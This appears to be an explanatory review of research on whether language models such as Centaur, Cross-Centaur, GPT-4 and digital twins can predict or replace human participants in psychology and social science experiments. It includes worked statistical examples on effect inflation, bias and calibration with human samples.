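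The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science before it published its article on Liu and Ding's study. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the broader programme "is not refuted", since the critics tested four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full prompt. But he thought the critics had shifted the burden of proof. Ding said the work was not meant to deny Centaur's value.

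Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) gave a more substantial answer in September 2026, in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Three of them had worked on Centaur, and Younes Strittmatter had co-written the critique by Namazova and colleagues. They accept that Centaur's behaviour departs from people's in places, but they argue that a simulator needs to be right only where theories disagree to help researchers choose between them.

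To test this, the researchers had language-model agents search for a theory of how people choose between two products that each have several ratings, some more reliable than others. In each of 25 cycles, the agents designed experiments on which two theories made different predictions, had Centaur answer as 25 simulated participants per experiment, and rewrote the theory that did worse. No people took part. According to the agents' best theory, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable and stop when one product has a clear enough lead. If neither product gets such a lead, they add up all the ratings, weighted by reliability.

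The researchers then compared the theories' predictions with the results of ten experiments on people. The table converts the predictions' mean squared errors into typical errors in the predicted share of people choosing a product.

| Theory | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Follow the most reliable rating that differs | 33 points |
| Count which product wins on more ratings | 40 points |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 14 points |
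| Theories found with people | 13 points |

The theory found with Centaur did almost as well as the theories found with people, which had the advantage of coming from these same ten experiments. This is the best evidence so far that Centaur can be useful for research despite its flaws. The two simple rules at the top are easy to beat, since both ignore how large a difference in ratings is. The agents also brought their own knowledge of psychology, so running the same search with plain Llama would help show how much Centaur's training contributed.

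Jagadish and colleagues explain that the task suited Centaur because it resembled an experiment in Psych-101, gave no feedback, and had independent rounds, so the trouble with sequences could not arise. They recommend switching to human participants when the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the training data. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed in games where players have to learn from one round to the next, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

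### Predicting one person across tasks

Psych-101 does not link the same person's choices in different experiments. Centaur can learn from earlier rounds of a game that a participant is cautious, but it was not trained to carry that over to another game. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that links each person's choices across tasks. The participants were 591 people in the United States, who made 261,551 choices in 12 tasks. The tasks fell into four groups: slot machines, trade-offs such as risk against reward, learning categories and quantities, and social choices such as sharing money. Each participant did tasks from at least two groups.

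Asano and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model about a ninth the size of Centaur, first on Psych-101 and then on the new data. The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, uses a person's choices in one task to predict the same person's choices in another. To check whether it uses the information about that person, they also tested it with a different person's choices and with none. The table shows the probability it assigned to the human choice, for people who were not in the training data.

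| Task to predict | Same person's choices | Another person's choices | No earlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Trade-offs | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Categories and quantities | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Social choices | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

Information about the right person helped in every group. It helped most with trade-offs, where it added 3 percentage points over information about someone else, and it added almost nothing for categories and quantities. People's attitudes to risk and delay may carry over between tasks better than the way they learn, though the tasks also differ in how much personal taste can affect the choices. Asano and colleagues warn that a stranger's choices can be harmful, but in this table they were slightly better than none, perhaps because they still contain information about how people in general respond.

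The gains are small partly because the test again measures prediction. After each round, Cross-Centaur sees the person's actual choice in the new task, and these choices soon reveal more about how the person plays it than an earlier task could. The person's history should help most in the first few rounds, when the model has little else to go on.

Cross-Centaur also did less well on tasks missing from its second round of training. It beat the version trained only on Psych-101 on nine of the 12 tasks, mostly by small margins, and did worse on the other three, including one about gambles. In a slot-machine task, it captured how well people did overall, but its predictions varied less from person to person than the people did.

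## Language models in place of human participants

Asano and colleagues trained Cross-Centaur to predict one person's next choice. Researchers who want a language model to replace participants usually want to know instead whether a new message, policy or wording would change a group's answers, and by how much. Several teams have checked simulated answers to such questions against large collections of real experiments.

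### Predicting the effect of an experiment

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans for *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026). The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects, each the difference between the average answers of groups that received different texts. For example, one group might read a message about vaccines and another an unrelated text before both say how likely they are to get vaccinated. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each condition, then subtracted one average from the other.

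GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The usually quoted correlation, 0.85, comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that covered slightly different data (476 effects and 105,165 participants). Memory of published results can't explain the match, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff.

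GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary that its predictions were around twice as large as the real effects. A correlation is not affected by this kind of error. If three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1.

The error matters to anyone who uses the model to plan a study. An experiment with two groups needs about 16 / d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. If the model predicts an effect of 0.4 and the real effect is 0.2, the researcher will recruit 100 people per group instead of 400 and have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the effect.

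Ranking effects is a safer use, since doubling every effect leaves the order unchanged. Ashokkumar and her colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once. The correlations across their 606 effects were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to Bickley, averaging the model's forecasts with people's gave better predictions than either alone. The researchers also tested a harmful use of the same ability, which was picking out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines. Bickley warns that a model may pick out such posts even if it refuses to write them.

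### Effects that people did not show

*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reports a similar comparison on experiments from five psychology and management journals, in which participants read a short scenario and answer questions about it. The first draft tested GPT-4 on 154 experiments. The published version covers 156 and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

Cui and her colleagues counted an effect as reproduced if the simulated data showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By this standard, the models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects but 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, as when an apology calms customers only if it comes quickly. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a wider gap in 133 findings about the media, with 76 percent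 of main effects reproduced but only 27 percent of interactions.

The models also produced a significant effect in 68 to 83 percent of the experiments in which people had shown no significant effect, which makes these success rates less impressive. In the draft, GPT-4 produced a significant effect in the right direction in 76 percent of the cases where people had shown one, and a significant effect in either direction in 71.6 percent of the cases where they had not. A significant result in a simulation is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence that people would show the effect.

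Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, so not all of these results are false alarms. Ning Li, one of the authors, gives another reason in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. People's answers vary a lot within each group, while a model's answers vary much less. Suppose that two scenarios differ by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, both for people and for the model. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.4, the test statistic is

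0.2 / (1.4 × √(2/100)) = 1.0

which is far from significant. Cui and her colleagues collected one and a half times as many simulated answers as there had been participants. With 150 answers per group and a standard deviation of 0.5, the statistic is

0.2 / (0.5 × √(2/150)) = 3.5

which is highly significant. The model got the difference between the scenarios exactly right and still turned a null result into a positive one. Measured in standard deviations, its effect is also 2.8 times as large as the human one. The models' narrow spread of answers could therefore explain much of the inflation, and researchers can check this by comparing raw differences instead of standardised ones.

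The models' effect sizes correlated at only about 0.5 with the human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists the two studies in one order and their correlations in the opposite order, so this figure is easy to confuse with the 0.85 from the other project. Part of the gap between the studies may come from the human data. Ashokkumar's experiments had about 1,700 participants each and Cui's about 350, and no model's effects can correlate highly with human effects that are measured imprecisely.

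Cui and her colleagues left out experiments that relied on real-life memories, physical measurements or group interaction, so their results apply to written scenarios. Hullman and colleagues report that even among those, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Li suspects that the safeguards developers build into their models caused the drop, since the models tended to give ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms.

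### Models of particular people

A digital twin is a language model that receives a lot of information about one real person and answers as that person would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy* describes the tests that the people and their twins took: a long-running survey of American attitudes, a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five social science experiments.

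On the attitude survey, the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. This does not mean that they got 85 percent of the answers right. The people took the survey again two weeks later, and some of their answers changed. Relative accuracy is

share of answers the twin gets right / share of answers the person repeats

If a person repeats 80 percent of their answers and the twin gets 68 percent right, the twin's relative accuracy is 85 percent. Olivier Toubia and colleagues later built a public set of twins from 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' raw accuracy was 72 percent and their relative accuracy was 88 percent, which implies that the people matched their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time.

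The adjustment is reasonable, since a twin can't be expected to predict an answer that the person gave on a whim. But a twin's accuracy can exceed the person's own consistency. Someone who randomly answers "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise will repeat their previous answer in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. A twin that always predicts "yes" will be right in 80 percent, for a relative accuracy of 80/68 = 118 percent. A score of 85 percent may therefore leave more room for improvement than it seems to.

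Relative accuracy also doesn't show how much the personal information helped. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this by inviting the people Toubia's twins were modelled on to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average distance between the person's and the twin's answers by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

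| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins were not significantly more accurate with the 500 answers than with the 14 demographic facts. If people were as consistent on the new questions as on the old ones, the twins' relative accuracy would be about 91 percent, compared with 90 percent for a model that knew nothing about the person and 77 percent for random answers.

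The correlations show a clearer benefit. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given the full information might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second shows who feels less in control. Ranking people correctly helps a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy. However, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people.

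Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose everyone rates honesty at about 6 and theft at about 1. A model that gives these ratings for everyone has a nearly perfect correlation across questions, even though its predictions reflect none of the differences between people.

The twins were not very good at estimating group averages either. On a typical outcome, their average was 0.35 standard deviations away from the people's. Asking five people would give an average error of the same size, since the average error from asking n people is about 0.8 / √n standard deviations. Peng and colleagues put the number at about ten people because they treat the average error as a root mean square.

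Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the errors. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model without personal information than to those of the people, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Too little variation is a serious fault in a simulated population but less serious in a forecast, because the best guess about someone unpredictable is close to the average. Other errors are harder to excuse. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and their answers expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did. They also tended to show unrealistically perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers.

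People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected for them. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one, which may also be due to memorisation of the classic experiment.

The main results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Replacing it with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or several others did not improve the results much, and Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. When the study appeared in Science Advances in September 2026, Sujata Gupta covered it for Science News in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. The headline is broader than the evidence, because a model can fail to predict what one person will say and still predict which of two messages will work better on a group.

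### The case for simulation

Jacy Anthis, a visiting scholar at Stanford, told Stanford University (2025) that researchers could add models to "any part of the social science research pipeline". He acknowledged that models often give biased, flattering or too uniform answers and generalise poorly to new settings, but thought another year of work could improve them substantially. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* describes uses that don't require perfect accuracy. A researcher could run a pilot on a model to find confusing questions, estimate how many participants a study will need, or combine simulated answers with human ones.

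Models have improved since then, but unevenly. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. After training, their best model's predictions for entirely new studies were 36 percent closer to the human distributions. In 2026, Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose models predicted the average well but still underestimated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data produced more realistic variety but often predicted individuals less accurately.

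Benjamin Manning and John Horton address the worry about new settings more formally. They define a family of experiments in advance, for example all versions of a game that differ in the number of players and the size of the payoffs, and draw a random sample of them for people to play. They use one part of the sample to find the prompts that best predict human choices and the other to measure their accuracy. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole family, including games nobody has played, and comes with a confidence interval.

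Hullman and colleagues accept this result but object to a much looser practice they call heuristic validation, in which a team shows that a model matches people in one setting and then treats the model's answers as human data in others. For example, researchers have argued that because models match people in trust games, they can be used to study human trust in general. Of 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with predictions made by people.

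They are also cautious about pilots, because few of the hypotheses that researchers explore are true. If 10 out of 100 are true, a model with rates close to Cui's might produce significant results for 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and 63 of the 90 false ones. The researcher would follow up 71 hypotheses, of which 11 percent are true, hardly more than the 10 percent at the start. Picking the largest predicted effects should work better than picking all the significant ones, but small effects will remain a problem. In four simulated experiments by Manning and other colleagues, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

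### When simulated answers can simply replace human ones

Hullman and colleagues draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions under which a researcher can use simulated answers as if they came from people.

One condition is no training leakage, meaning that the model was not trained on the scenarios used to test it. If its training data included descriptions of them, its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on others. Leakage is hard to rule out for commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their training data. Published test sets can also become training data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses 63 of Cui's studies for training, so those studies can no longer test that model.

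A researcher can avoid leakage by using only scenarios from after the model's training cutoff. But Lin points out that a model trained before a major social movement cannot reflect how the movement changed people's attitudes. The model may therefore be most out of date on the scenarios that are safest from leakage. Manning and Horton's approach avoids this problem because their random sample measures accuracy correctly even if the model has memorised some of the games, though only for the family of games they defined.

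The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to the variables that the researcher is studying. Suppose that Democrats give 5 dollars more than Republicans to some charity. A model overestimates every Democrat's gift by 2 dollars and underestimates every Republican's by 2. If the groups are the same size, the average error is zero, but the simulated difference between them is 9 dollars instead of 5. In a regression with a single variable Z and an error ε in the model's answers, the bias is

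Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Here Z is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. Dividing the covariance of 1 by the variance of 0.25 gives the 4 extra dollars.

Labels that are mostly accurate can still bias an estimate. In a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but a regression using those labels gave an estimate off by roughly 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time, because their formula accounts for random variation between cases but not for errors that all push the estimate the same way.

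A model that predicts most people's answers correctly can still greatly exaggerate the difference between two groups. Suppose 50 percent of one group of 1,000 people would say "yes" to a question, and 40 percent of another group of 1,000 would. The model is right about 90 percent of the people in each group, but it wrongly predicts "yes" for the rest of the first group and "no" for the rest of the second. The simulated shares are then 60 and 30 percent, so a difference of 10 points becomes one of 30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 26 to 34. Simulating more people would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be about 20 points too high.

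GPT-4's predictions for the 70 American experiments fail this condition. When a predicted effect is twice the real one, the errors depend on which text people read, which is the variable under study. Hullman and colleagues add that a researcher could confirm the condition only by knowing how people would answer, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

### Correcting the model with a human sample

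Statistical calibration avoids the second condition by measuring the model's errors on a smaller group of real people. Suppose that a model predicts the answers of 10,000 people on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average prediction is 42. The researcher then asks 200 of these people, chosen at random. Their answers average 30, while the model's predictions for the same 200 average 41. The model is 11 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate for everyone is

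42 − (41 − 30) = 31

The estimate is higher than the 30 from the human sample because the model's predictions were one point lower for the 200 people sampled than for all 10,000. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many people with low answers, and the correction allows for that.

The same calculation can start from the human average and give the model's information a weight, λ:

30 − λ × (41 − 42) = 30 + λ

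With λ = 1 the estimate is 31, and with λ = 0 the researcher ignores the model. The estimate is unbiased whichever fixed weight the researcher picks, however bad the model is, but some weights make it more precise. If the number of predictions is very large, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

where n is the number of people, σ_Y is the standard deviation of their answers, σ_f is that of the predictions, and ρ is the correlation between the two. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y / σ_f, and then equals

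σ_Y² (1 − ρ²) / n

Without the model, the variance would be σ_Y² / n. The human sample therefore gives the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) people would without the model. With a correlation of 0.5 this is n / 0.75, so even an unlimited supply of simulated answers raises the effective sample size by at most a third, from 200 people to about 267.

If people's answers and the model's predictions vary equally, the best weight in this example is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 30.5. A weight of 1 gives 31, with the same variance as the estimate of 30 from people alone. If both standard deviations are 20, the human sample alone gives 30 ± 2.8 and the best calibrated estimate is 30.5 ± 2.4. The uncorrected simulation gives a wrong estimate, 42 ± 0.4, that looks far more precise.

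The gain from digital twins would be tiny. With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, a study of 200 people with twins would be about as precise as one of 208 people without them. The 0.85 from the experiments on Americans does not belong in the formula, since it measures how well GPT-4 predicted differences between conditions, not between people in the same condition.

The gains in practice have also been small. David Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones in a study of moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, this made the human sample equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.34 in the formula above. In a test on two large social surveys, with 100 human answers each time, the gain was up to 14 percent. In *Using large language models as a source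 of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when different versions of the method make an experiment more precise, and offer software that divides a budget between human answers and predictions.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each participant costs. A 13 percent gain saves almost nothing for a student surveying classmates, but could pay for itself in a medical trial where each participant costs thousands of dollars. The researcher also needs enough people to measure the model's errors reliably, and Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with that many people would be just as satisfied without the model. Calibration also can't fix a bad human sample. If the 200 people are all students, the simplest version of the method corrects the model towards students' answers.

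### Useful predictions without a shared process

None of these methods requires the model to decide as people do. In the formula for the value of a sample, the only measure of the model is the correlation between its guesses and the real answers, so a researcher could replace it with an equation that guesses each person's answer from their age and postcode. If the equation's guesses also had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 people would again be worth 267.

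Accurate predictions of experimental effects don't show that a model responds by the same process as human participants either. In the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, human forecasters did about as well as GPT-4 by judging how other people would react to a message, rather than reacting to it themselves. GPT-4 may have done something similar, drawing on what people have written about persuasion.

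Calibration can help even when a model's predictions run opposite to people's answers. If the model tends to predict low numbers for people who give high ones, with a correlation of −0.5, the best λ is negative, and the 200 people still give an estimate as precise as 267 would without the model.
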